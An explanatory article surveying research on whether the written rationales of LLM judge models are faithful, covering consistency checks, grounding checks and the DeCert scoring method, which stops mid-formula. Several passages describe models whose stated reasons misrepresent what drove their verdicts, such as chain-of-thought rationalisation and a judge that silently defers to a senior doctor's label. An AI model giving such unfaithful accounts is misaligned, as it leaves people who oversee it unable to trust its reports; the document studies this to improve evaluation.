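# Are the explanations of AI judge models faithful? Consistency checks and expert human rating

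## Judge models, their rationales and four questions to ask of them

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or accepts texts written by a person or another model. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), it has spread because human evaluators are costly and hard to scale, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count overlapping words, often match human opinion poorly on complex or creative writing. Unlike those metrics, a judge model can give reasons for its decision. People tend to read these reasons as an explanation of the decision, but they may not be one. The same survey lists "unreliable or hallucinated rationales" among the known weaknesses of judge models.

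### What a judge receives and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the $n$ texts under judgment, $C$ is the context of the evaluation (such as instructions and criteria), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. The judge assesses a single text when $n = 1$ and can compare texts when $n$ is larger. The result may be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or prose. Within the result, the verdict is the decision itself, and the rationale is the judge's written explanation of it. The evidence is all the material available to the judge, including any source document.

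Benchmarks are the most familiar use of judge models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave twelve judge models an instruction and two responses, A and B. For each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality), the judge had to choose A, B or a tie, and in some conditions it had to give a rationale before each verdict. Human annotators did the same for all 2,205 pairs, so the researchers could compare the models' verdicts and reasons with the humans'.

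Judges also supply the reward for training other models. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe, a judge checks a response against a list of criteria and returns true or false for each. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Training then pushes the model towards responses that earn more. The rationale appears nowhere in the formula. If every rationale were nonsense and the verdicts stayed the same, the training run would go exactly as before. (Some researchers now train generative reward models, as judges in this role are called, on their rationales too.)

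When judges review documents, by contrast, someone may well read their reasons and act on them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges rank two summaries of a source document and explain the ranking. Fact-checking is similar. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that receive a claim with a body of evidence and choose among "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "insufficient".

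### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

A judge can write its rationale before or after its verdict. A rationale that comes first is a form of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before an answer. Most language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, so a rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a system called FLEUR that scores an image caption before it is asked "Why?", so its answer cannot change the score.

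The order in which a judge model gives its score and its reasons can matter a good deal. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports one configuration in which GPT-4 gave dialogues a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it scored first. The reasons were similar in both cases, so it may be hard to infer the score from them.

It is less clear which order is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread degradation when judges had to give a verdict without an explanation. In fact-checking, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found small differences in both directions. With the justification first, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model check whether each rationale supported its verdict. Rationales written after the verdict did better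 than those written before it in seven of eight settings. This is perhaps to be expected, since a judge that has already given its verdict only has to write a rationale that fits. A good fit is therefore easy to produce in this order and is little evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

Reasons that a model writes before its verdict are not necessarily the real reasons for it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can be a rationalisation after the fact, because a biasing input can flip the answer without any sign of it in the stated reasoning (recounted in Mittal and Arike, *C2-Faith*, 2026). In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and asked for the answer early. They found that the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions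 but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought by default, generally do better on such tests but still fail them at times.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* says that the company does not expose these models' raw reasoning and offers only a summary on request. A judge built on such a model may therefore produce a hidden chain of thought, a summary of it and a visible rationale. Even when the rationale appears before the verdict in the visible output, the model may have already reached that verdict in its hidden reasoning.

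### Four questions and one line of clinical notes

There are at least four things to ask about a judge's output:

1. Is the verdict right?
2. Does the rationale support the verdict? If the rationale, read alone, points to the verdict that the judge gave, the output has rationale–verdict consistency.
3. Is the rationale true to the evidence? This is grounding. A rationale with even one claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support is a hallucinated rationale.
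4. Did the reasons in the rationale drive the verdict? If what the rationale reports is what in fact caused the verdict, it has process faithfulness.

A constructed example shows how the four questions can have different answers. A patient's clinical notes read "penicillin allergy, azithromycin for five days", but a summary of them reads "penicillin allergy, azithromycin for seven days". The judge must decide whether the summary is accurate, and the correct verdict is "inaccurate". Here are four possible outputs.

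| Rationale | Verdict | Right? | Consistent? | Grounded? | Process-faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The notes give five days of azithromycin, the summary seven." | Inaccurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign against it |
| "The notes record no allergy, but the summary lists one." | Inaccurate | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| "The notes give five days of azithromycin, the summary seven." | Accurate | No | No | Yes | No |
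| "The notes give five days of azithromycin, the summary seven." | Inaccurate, but "accurate" once a label names a senior doctor as the summary's author | Yes, without the label | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who checks only that the verdict is correct, or only that the reasons fit it, will give full marks to the judge that wrote the rationale about the missing allergy. Yet a clerk who used this rationale to correct the summary would delete a real penicillin allergy and leave the wrong duration in place. The rationale may also be fully process-faithful, since the false claim did produce the verdict if the model misprocessed the notes in this way. Hallucination and unfaithfulness are therefore different faults, and a rationale can have either one without the other.

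Any reader would notice the mistake when the judge points out the wrong duration and then returns "accurate", but software that extracts only the verdict would not detect it. This inconsistency also tells us something about how the judge reached its verdict. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation has to favour the model's answer over the opposite answer. A reason for "inaccurate" cannot fully explain why the judge returned "accurate". Perhaps the model treated two days as too small a difference to matter, but then the rationale leaves out that step. Consistency is necessary for process faithfulness but not sufficient.

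The judge that changes its verdict for a senior doctor gives a rationale that is true and fits the verdict, but is incomplete. The mismatch in duration that it cites may have contributed to the verdict when the label was absent. But the mismatch is not enough by itself to settle the verdict, as a reader would assume, because the judge reaches the opposite verdict when the same mismatch appears under a senior doctor's name. The author's rank also affects the verdict, and the rationale omits it. Researchers test for this fault by planting such labels.

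Real judges show some of these splits too. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the responses, and asked which response each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with a human label, which came from a single annotator and was then reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. Even so, a judge's rationale seems seldom to reveal a wrong verdict by arguing against it.

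A right verdict can also rest on poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response the human expert preferred. The expert had noted, among other things, that the rejected response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3 caught both faults, but o3-mini missed them and praised the winner for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading.

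### Why a reader can judge plausibility but not faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Most later work on the subject relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a court that sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

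Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing they find it, but not its faithfulness, which depends on how the text relates to a computation they cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct answers to check explanations against.

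In the clinical case, the judge with the sound rationale and the judge that defers to senior doctors write the same sentence and, when there is no label, give the same verdict. Even a physician with thirty years' experience would have to rate the two outputs identically, because nothing in the text shows that one judge's verdicts can depend on a doctor's rank.

An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works.

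A competent human rater with the notes and the summary can still judge whether the verdict is right, whether the reasons support it and whether the reasons are true. Process faithfulness needs indirect tests, most of which involve changing something and running the model again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls these tests proxies, notes that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, and says that validating them is an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful in every case, and would rather ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task.

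### The same words in different senses

Anyone who compares results across papers has to watch the vocabulary. "Faithfulness" and "consistency" each have several meanings, sometimes within one paper.

| Term in the paper | What it means there | Plainer name |
|---|---|---|
| "Faithfulness", Jacovi and Goldberg | The explanation reflects the process behind the output | Process faithfulness |
| "Faithfulness", Mittal and Arike | Each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing | Soundness and completeness of the argument |
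| "Self-consistency", Mikhailov and colleagues | The verdict that software infers from the rationale is the judge's own | Rationale–verdict consistency |
| "Consistency", Mikhailov and colleagues | The verdict survives when the two responses swap places | Stability under reordering |
| "Consistency", Zhao and Daumé | The explanation favours the model's answer over its negation | Rationale–verdict consistency |
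| "Consistency rate", *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | The answer with the higher score also wins the head-to-head comparison | Agreement between scoring and comparing |
| "Rationale consistency", Wang and colleagues | The share of people's reasons that also appear in the judge's list | Agreement with human reasons |

Wang and colleagues' term, "rationale consistency", is the easiest to misread. In the advertisement example, o3-mini scored zero because its reasons differed from the expert's, even though they supported its verdict well enough. In research on summarisation, "faithful" has one more sense, which is grounding, since a faithful summary is one that sticks to its source.

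Plainer names avoid most of the confusion. Rationale–verdict consistency means only that the reasons fit the decision, and grounding means only that they fit the evidence. Process faithfulness means that the reasons given are what caused the decision, and agreement between texts is not enough to establish that.

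## Checking whether a rationale supports its verdict

Rationale–verdict consistency is the easiest of the four properties to test, since the test needs little beyond the judge's own output. Nobody has to know the right verdict or read the source document. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the verdict from the output, along with any words in the rationale that merely announce it.
2. Give what remains to a reader who has not seen the verdict. The reader can be a person, a language model or a smaller model built for comparing sentences.
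3. Ask which verdict the rationale points to, and allow "can't tell" as an answer.
4. Compare the answer with the verdict that the judge gave.

In the clinical example, the judge that noted the wrong duration but returned "accurate" fails this test. The judge that overlooked the recorded allergy passes, because a reader without the notes cannot tell that its claim is false.

### Using an NLI model as the reader

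Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. NLI models are small enough to run on many thousands of rationales. Mikhailov and colleagues used one to estimate how strongly each rationale from their twelve judges entailed three English statements: that response A is better, that response B is better, and that the two are equally good. The statement with the highest probability became the implied verdict. A judge's self-consistency is how often the implied verdict matches the judge's actual verdict, averaged so that A, B and tie count equally. Without this weighting, an NLI model that always chose "tie" would produce high self-consistency scores wherever ties are common.

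An NLI model also makes mistakes, so researchers need to test it on rationales whose verdicts are known. Mikhailov and colleagues could do this because their annotators had explained every preference in writing. The NLI model identified the annotators' preferences with 81–88% accuracy in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. In thirteen of the Yoruba rationales, annotators wrote that response B was the best in every respect, but the model assigned all thirteen to A. The researchers left Yoruba out of their combined NLI results.

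In the other six languages, human rationales scored 82.7% on the class-balanced measure, while the judges ranged from 60.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of a judge's shortfall from 100% may therefore come from the NLI model's errors, so a score of 75% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge contradicts itself a quarter of the time.

A human check suggests that the NLI model often misreads rationales. Its labels matched the annotators' on only 72% of the 390 judge rationales described earlier. In 40 of the 109 mismatches, it inferred a tie where a person saw a preference, and in another 30 it swapped A and B. The annotators seem reliable, since they recovered the right label from 99% of 75 rationales written by people, and when two of them read the same judge rationale, they agreed 92% of the time.

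The NLI model's agreement with the annotators also varied by judge. It was 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% for Qwen3-32B's, though these figures are rough because each judge had just 24 to 39 rationales. A ranking of judges by self-consistency may therefore partly reflect how easily the NLI model can process their prose.

The model's confidence gives some indication of when it is wrong. It agreed with the annotators 84% of the time when its highest probability was at least 0.5, and 61% of the time when it was lower. Someone running this check could send the low-confidence cases to a person, but that would be a lot of work, since only 44% of the judges' rationales reached 0.5.

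### Leaked verdicts, vague reasons and ties

Many rationales open with a sentence such as "Response B is better because...", which lets a reader infer the verdict without considering the reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues tried two ways of removing such statements. Deleting explicit labels and verdict lines changed only 2.6% of rationales and barely affected the results. They then also deleted every sentence containing a word like "better", "preferred", "equally" or "tie". This changed 28% of rationales and left 6.5% with almost no text. They excluded those, and self-consistency among the rest fell from 70.7% to 64.3%.

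Some of that drop probably occurred because the deletions removed reasons along with clues to the verdict. A phrase like "better sentence structure" is both, and the figure for human rationales also fell, from 82.7% to 71.1%. In one case, Gemini compared two lists of selling points for survey software and chose response B. After the deletion, its rationale still criticised A for mixing up general benefits with real selling points, from which a person would probably infer B. The NLI model gave all three statements a probability near zero, and the checking software returned A because it always takes the highest of the three. Returning "can't tell" when all three probabilities are below a set minimum would prevent this kind of error.

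Leaks are harder to remove from a chain of thought, which tends to reach the answer before the final line. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, studied models that reason step by step about images. They used a language model to label the reasoning, one sentence at a time, as supporting a positive answer, a negative answer or neither. On a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations, the reasoning typically reached its answer about three quarters of the way through. Deleting only the last line would therefore leave most of these answers in the text.

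The same researchers also ran a version of the whole check, which they call rationale sufficiency. A language model answered each question using the vision-language model's written reasoning, without seeing the image. Its accuracy closely followed that of the vision-language models on most benchmarks. On a set of illustrated mathematics problems, it did somewhat worse than Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B, which suggests that their written reasoning left out steps.

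Rationale sufficiency compares the reader's answers with the correct answers, whereas a consistency check has to compare them with the model's own. A model and a reader can each be right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions yet agree on only 40% of them, if they are never wrong on the same question. Similar accuracy is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that each rationale supports the answer that came with it.

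The reader needs a separate option for vague rationales, such as "can't tell". "Both responses are helpful, though one is somewhat stronger" doesn't contradict any verdict, but it doesn't support choosing A or B either. If the reader has to pick A, B or tie, a blind guess will match the judge's verdict about a third of the time, so some vague rationales will pass by luck. In the human check by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators chose "can't tell" for 7.7% of judge rationales, and their notes pointed to ungrammatical Norwegian and Urdu. They flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8%. A check that counts unclear rationales as contradictions will therefore make judges look more self-contradictory than they are.

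Ties are hard to check because a judge can reach one by praising both responses or by faulting both, and "equally good" is a poor description of two bad answers. Mikhailov and colleagues tried "equally good or equally bad", as well as separate statements for the two cases, but neither worked better. The difficulty may lie in the rationales themselves. A rationale that lists a strength and a weakness of each response can support either a tie or a narrow preference, depending on how much weight each point gets, and the rationale often omits this.

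### Auditors that see the verdict

A language model can also do the check with the verdict in view, by deciding whether the rationale supports it. This makes it easier to separate contradictions from vague reasons. The drawback is that a model that already knows the verdict may read a vague rationale charitably, which a reader who has to infer the verdict cannot do. (Model graders have more general weaknesses too, which apply to any version of the check that relies on one.)

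Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used an auditor of this kind. Five judge models had to decide whether a short program met its written requirement, without running it. The researchers took over 700 tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Two of their prompts asked for reasons after the verdict, and one of these also asked for a corrected program. GPT-4o was then instructed to label each verdict and its rationale as consistent, contradictory or unclear, ignoring whether the code was correct. GPT-4o was also one of the five judges, so it audited some of its own rationales.

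The judges' verdicts contradicted their rationales in different directions. GPT-4o had 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected a program that its rationale described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147, and in 88% of them it accepted a program while pointing out faults in it. Most of the contradictions from Llama 3.1 8B (98) and Mistral Small 3.1 (158) were also acceptances of this kind. If a company's software merges any code that gets a "yes", these contradictions let through programs that the judge described as defective, and nobody will find out unless they read the rationales.

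Jin and Chen report counts of contradictions, so calculating rates requires an assumption about how many rationales each judge wrote. Each judge assessed over 1,400 programs under each of the two prompts. If it wrote a rationale every time, contradictions made up roughly 2% of GPT-4o's rationales and between 5% and 6% of Gemini's and Mistral's. But the longer prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no", so the true rates may be higher.

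Asking for more text didn't reliably help. When the prompt also asked for a corrected program, the number of contradictory or unclear rationales rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, to check their criterion-by-criterion judges. They gave it the answer and the criterion as well as the verdict and the rationale. A "true" verdict is consistent only if the rationale supports every required part of the criterion, but for a "false" verdict the rationale only has to show that one part is missing, contradicted or insufficient. A rationale too vague to support the verdict counts as inconsistent.

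An auditor needs to see the criterion because some criteria describe faults. If the criterion is "is overly verbose" and the rationale calls the answer concise, the verdict that matches it is "false". An auditor who knew only that the judge had praised the answer would expect "true" and report a contradiction that isn't there.

Zhang and colleagues also had judges assess all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. The consistency of a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, dropped substantially, while the changes for the larger GPT-OSS-20B were mixed. A small model that has to write a dozen explanations and verdicts in one call may mismatch them.

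### Scores on a scale

Numeric scores are harder to check because most rationales don't determine a specific number. A reader told that an answer "covers the dose and the duration but leaves out the side effects" might reasonably infer any score from 5 to 8 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues told their auditor to accept a 0-to-10 score if it reasonably summarized the rationale, without requiring an exact match. Even with this allowance, true-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their rationales than scores were in seven of eight settings.

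A looser rule lets a judge make more errors and still pass. School mathematics shows how large those errors can be. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judge models mark 224 real exam answers from high-school students. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, and had to reason before it scored. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as the expert for 38% of the answers and was off by two points or more for 29%. The marking scheme was clear enough for people. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two scores matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points.

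Mao and colleagues then sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini's score was at least two points off the expert's. In 26 of them, the two disagreed about how serious an error was. After a calculation mistake, Gemini often gave partial credit for later work that the expert did not reward under the grading scheme. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

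These categories describe disagreements with an expert, which a judge can have without contradicting itself. But they point to a kind of error that the consistency check can miss. Suppose a judge writes "sign error in line 3, but the later steps follow from it" and gives 9 points out of 12. That score may be right under a marking scheme that rewards later steps after a mistake, but the answer might deserve only 4 under a stricter one. Because the rationale fits both scores, a judge can identify an error correctly, give far too many points and still pass, unless the auditor applies the marking scheme.

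One remedy is to have the judge state how many points it gives or deducts at each step. Readers can then check the total by adding up the points, and any excessive credit is at least visible.

### Measuring how much a rationale adds

Zhao and Daumé replace the pass-or-fail question with a quantity. They ask how far a rationale shifts a model towards its own verdict, using an older statistical idea called the weight of evidence. Let $q$ be the question together with the text under judgment, $a$ the model's verdict, $\lnot a$ the opposite verdict and $e$ the explanation. The score is

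$$C'(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\lnot a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\lnot a \mid q)}$$

where $M$ is the probability that the model assigns. The first term is the log-odds of the verdict when the model has the explanation in front of it, and the second is the log-odds without it. A positive score means that the explanation made the verdict more likely. Following earlier work on the weight of evidence, Zhao and Daumé treat a score above 2 as consistent.

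By Bayes' rule, the same quantity can also be computed from how much more likely the model is to write this explanation for $a$ than for $\lnot a$. A reason that supports both verdicts equally well has a weight of evidence near zero. In one of Zhao and Daumé's examples, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's positive language both when explaining why the review is genuine and when explaining why it is fake. They compute the score from the verdict's probability instead of the explanation's, because the probability of a whole passage is harder to estimate well and depends on the passage's length.

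Here are three made-up cases, with natural logarithms, in which the judge's verdict on the clinical summary is "inaccurate".

| Rationale | Probability of "inaccurate" without it | With it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The notes give five days of azithromycin, the summary seven." | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| "The summary is short and mentions an allergy." | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| "The notes give five days of azithromycin, the summary seven." | 0.99 | 0.97 | −1.1 |

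In the top row, the odds rise from 1.5 to 19, a factor of about 12.7, whose logarithm is 2.5. In the bottom row, the same good rationale gets a negative score because the odds were already very high and fell slightly.

Zhao and Daumé tested three fairly old open-weight models on telling genuine hotel and product reviews from fake ones. The score was below zero for 85.6% of the explanations from Mistral 7B, 75.4% from Llama 2 13B and 61.7% from Yi 1.5 9B. They conclude that most of the explanations were inconsistent, and therefore unfaithful.

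## Checking whether a rationale is grounded in the evidence

A rationale can fit its verdict and still be false, like the one in the clinical example that did not account for the recorded allergy. A grounding check compares each claim in the rationale with the evidence. This takes more work than checking whether the rationale fits the verdict, and how well it works depends a lot on the kind of claim.

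### Splitting, matching and labelling

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the rationale into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately.
2. Find the passage in the evidence that each claim relies on.
3. Label the claim as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or absent from it.

Suppose a judge rejects the same clinical summary with this rationale: "The notes give five days of azithromycin for a chest infection, but the summary gives seven and leaves out the allergy."

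| Atomic claim | Relevant passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The notes give five days of azithromycin | Notes: "azithromycin for five days" | Supported |
| The azithromycin is for a chest infection | None | Absent |
| The summary gives seven days | Summary: "azithromycin for seven days" | Supported |
| The summary leaves out the allergy | Summary: "penicillin allergy" | Contradicted |

This is a hallucinated rationale because the summary contradicts one of its claims and nothing in the notes supports another. Someone reading quickly would probably still approve it, since the verdict is right and the two supported claims are enough to justify it.

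*VeriGraph* (2026), which checks the answers of data-analysis agents, uses a language model for the splitting and again for the labelling. It also extracts the numbers in each claim, so that it can look for evidence containing the same numbers. Its labels are simply "supported" and "not supported", which puts a contradicted claim in the same category as one that the evidence never mentions. For judge rationales it is worth keeping these apart. The judge may have guessed the chest infection from general knowledge of what azithromycin treats, but it must have misread the summary to say that the allergy was missing. (How much each error matters is a further question, which rating scales for human experts handle with severity levels.)

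Models that do the labelling can also confuse claims the evidence contradicts with claims it doesn't address. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that extracts encyclopedic knowledge from a language model and fact-checks it, instructs its checker to label a claim "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label is "insufficient". Without this rule, a naive checker labels unaddressed claims as refuted and so overcounts false claims.

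Splitting a rationale into claims can introduce errors. Nobody can check "it omits the second one" on its own, so the splitter has to replace pronouns with what they refer to. It also has to keep conditions, since "too long for a text message" is a different claim from "too long".

Asking a model whether a rationale as a whole is correct, without splitting it first, can give unreliable ratings. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judge models on explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were barely related to the explanations' fidelity, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.) One of the judges did far better, with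 an AUROC of 0.96, on the narrower question of whether changing exactly the facts that the explanation names would get the request approved.

### Which claims are hard to verify

Quotations are the easiest to check, because software can search the evidence for the exact words. But a rationale can quote the evidence accurately and still reason badly. For example, it might quote "azithromycin for five days" from last year's prescription and pass the search. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of legal reasoning about Canadian statutes, therefore uses string matching only as a first filter. A judge model then checks a sample of the answers that pass. It must work through the statute before it reads an answer's conclusion, and name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks.

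Checking a paraphrase requires a model that can detect whether the passage entails the claim. An NLI model can often do this when the claim rests on one sentence. Claims about numbers are harder to check. For *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) built 500 synthetic series of numbers, each with a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect explanation. Six language models then labelled the explanations one at a time. Accuracy ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Qwen3 8B, where guessing would get 33%. The researchers call judge models reliable for this task, mainly because all six were better at checking explanations than at writing them. That seems generous, since two of the six scored roughly at the level of guessing. When software can compute the number in a claim, computing it is safer than relying on a judge model.

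A comparison involves at least two observations and a standard for weighing them. For example, a judge might call A clearer than B because A defines its terms and B doesn't. A checker can verify both observations, but no passage establishes that A is clearer, because that is partly a matter of judgment. Similarly, finding an error in A doesn't show that B is better, since B may contain a worse one.

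Claims that something is missing are also hard to check, because there is no passage to retrieve. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note in which one fact had been added, altered or omitted. They measured how well each judge's scores separated the flawed note from an intact copy, with 0.5 being chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

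Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't make the judges good enough at detecting omissions to be useful. Replacing the open question ("is anything missing?") with closed ones, by listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each in the note, helped. But the two methods that did this found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, at false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. Both failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

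A checker can therefore test a rationale's claim that "the summary omits the duration" fairly easily, because it knows what to look for. Checking the claim that "the summary leaves nothing out" is much harder, because the checker has to list everything in the notes first, and the results from Fox and colleagues suggest that it will miss a good deal.

Checking a rationale also requires knowing whether the evidence is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses the rule that missing information justifies a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, including the right entity, period and attribute. For example, anyone with the full notes from a visit can check that they record no allergy, but this doesn't establish that the patient has no allergies. A checker that retrieves only the three most relevant passages can't verify even that the notes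 record no allergy.

Finally, some claims depend on outside knowledge, such as "five days is a standard course of azithromycin". A strict check labels this claim absent, although it is true and relevant. A more lenient check lets the checking model use what it knows, so the check is only as good as that knowledge. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the lenient approach. A strict check would be impractical there, because a judge comparing two answers to a physics question has no source document, and almost every claim about correctness relies on outside knowledge. The checker must confirm both that a claim describes the response accurately and that any assessment in it is right. If the rationale calls a calculation correct, the checker must work through the calculation instead of relying on the response's own assertion.

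### Mistakes by the checker

A checking model can accept false claims or reject true ones. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used a model to judge whether rationales were grounded and compared its decisions with the majority view of human annotators. The model accepted 247 rationales, and the majority of annotators accepted 238 of those (96%). The majority also accepted 33 that the model rejected, or 12% of the 271 they accepted in total.

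People could use a checker with this pattern of errors as a first screen and review only the rationales it rejects. The checker cost under two cents per rationale, compared with an estimated 60 cents for three annotators. But the 96% is less impressive if most of the rationales were grounded, because a checker that accepted everything would then also score well.

Judges sometimes reject correct answers. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a question in German about which kind of dragon nests in certain coastal mountains. The system answered correctly and quoted the source, but the judge gave it a 1, the lowest possible score, while a human reviewer gave it a 4. An added framing sentence seems to have triggered the judge's check for contradictions.

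### DeCert: scoring the whole argument

A list of labelled claims doesn't show how the claims fit together. One false premise can undermine every claim that depends on it, and a rationale can omit the issue that should decide the choice even if all its claims are true. Sun and colleagues' system, DeCert, is designed to account for both problems. It treats the rationale for choosing response A or B as a certificate for that decision and needs no reference rationale.

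DeCert first turns the rationale into a graph of atomic claims. Each claim has a type, a criterion that it belongs to (such as correctness), the evidence it cites and its parents, which are the claims it was inferred from. Suppose that a judge compares two summaries of the clinical notes and prefers A:

- Claim 1: the notes give five days of azithromycin.
- Claim 2: summary A gives five days and summary B gives seven.
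- Claim 3, inferred from claims 1 and 2: A is more correct.

**Soundness.** For each claim $j$, a model estimates $g_j$, how well the evidence supports its factual content, and $\ell_j$, how well it follows from its parents. Both run from 0 to 1. A plain observation has no parents, so its $\ell_j$ is 1, and a pure inference adds no new facts, so its $g_j$ is 1. The claim's own validity is $\nu_j = g_j \ell_j$. Its validity within the argument is

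$$q_j = \min_{h} \nu_h$$

where $h$ ranges over the claim and everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. If claims 1 and 2 score 0.95 and the inference scores 0.9, claim 3 gets 0.9. If the notes turn out to give seven days and claim 1 scores only 0.1, claim 3 falls to 0.1 as well, although the inference itself is as good as before.

Each criterion $k$ then gets a score $s_k$, equal to the lowest $q_j$ among its claims, and the overall soundness is

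$$S_{\text{snd}} = \prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}$$

where $\omega_k$ is the criterion's weight and the weights sum to 1. A criterion that the rationale never mentions gets $s_k = 1$, since a judge that says nothing about clarity has said nothing false about it. With a weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on clarity, the good version of this rationale has a soundness of $0.9^{0.6} \approx 0.94$ and the bad version $0.1^{0.6} \approx 0.25$.

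**Coverage.** A separate model reads the question and both responses, but not the rationale, and lists up to six issues that ought to affect the decision. Each issue $t$ has an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3. DeCert then matches issues to claims:

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\max_P \sum_{t,j} \rho_t P_{tj} m_{tj} q_j}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

Here $m_{tj}$ is 1 if claim $j$ fully addresses issue $t$, 0.5 if it partly addresses it and 0 if it doesn't. $P_{tj}$ is 1 if the two are matched. Each claim can match only one issue, so a vague remark can't get credit for several. If the list contains the wrong duration (importance 3) and B's heavy use of abbreviations (importance 1), the good version of the rationale covers only the duration and scores $3 \times 0.9 / 4 \approx 0.68$.

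**Decision support.** The remaining question is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. For each criterion, let $d_k$ be the true comparison, from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). The verified claims confine $d_k$ to an interval $[L_k, U_k]$. If they establish nothing about a criterion, its interval is the full range $[-1, 1]$. Let $c_k$ be the midpoint of the interval and $r_k$ half its width. With $v = 1$ for a verdict of A and $v = -1$ for B, the support for the verdict in the worst case is

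$$B(v) = \sum_k \omega_k (v c_k - r_k)$$

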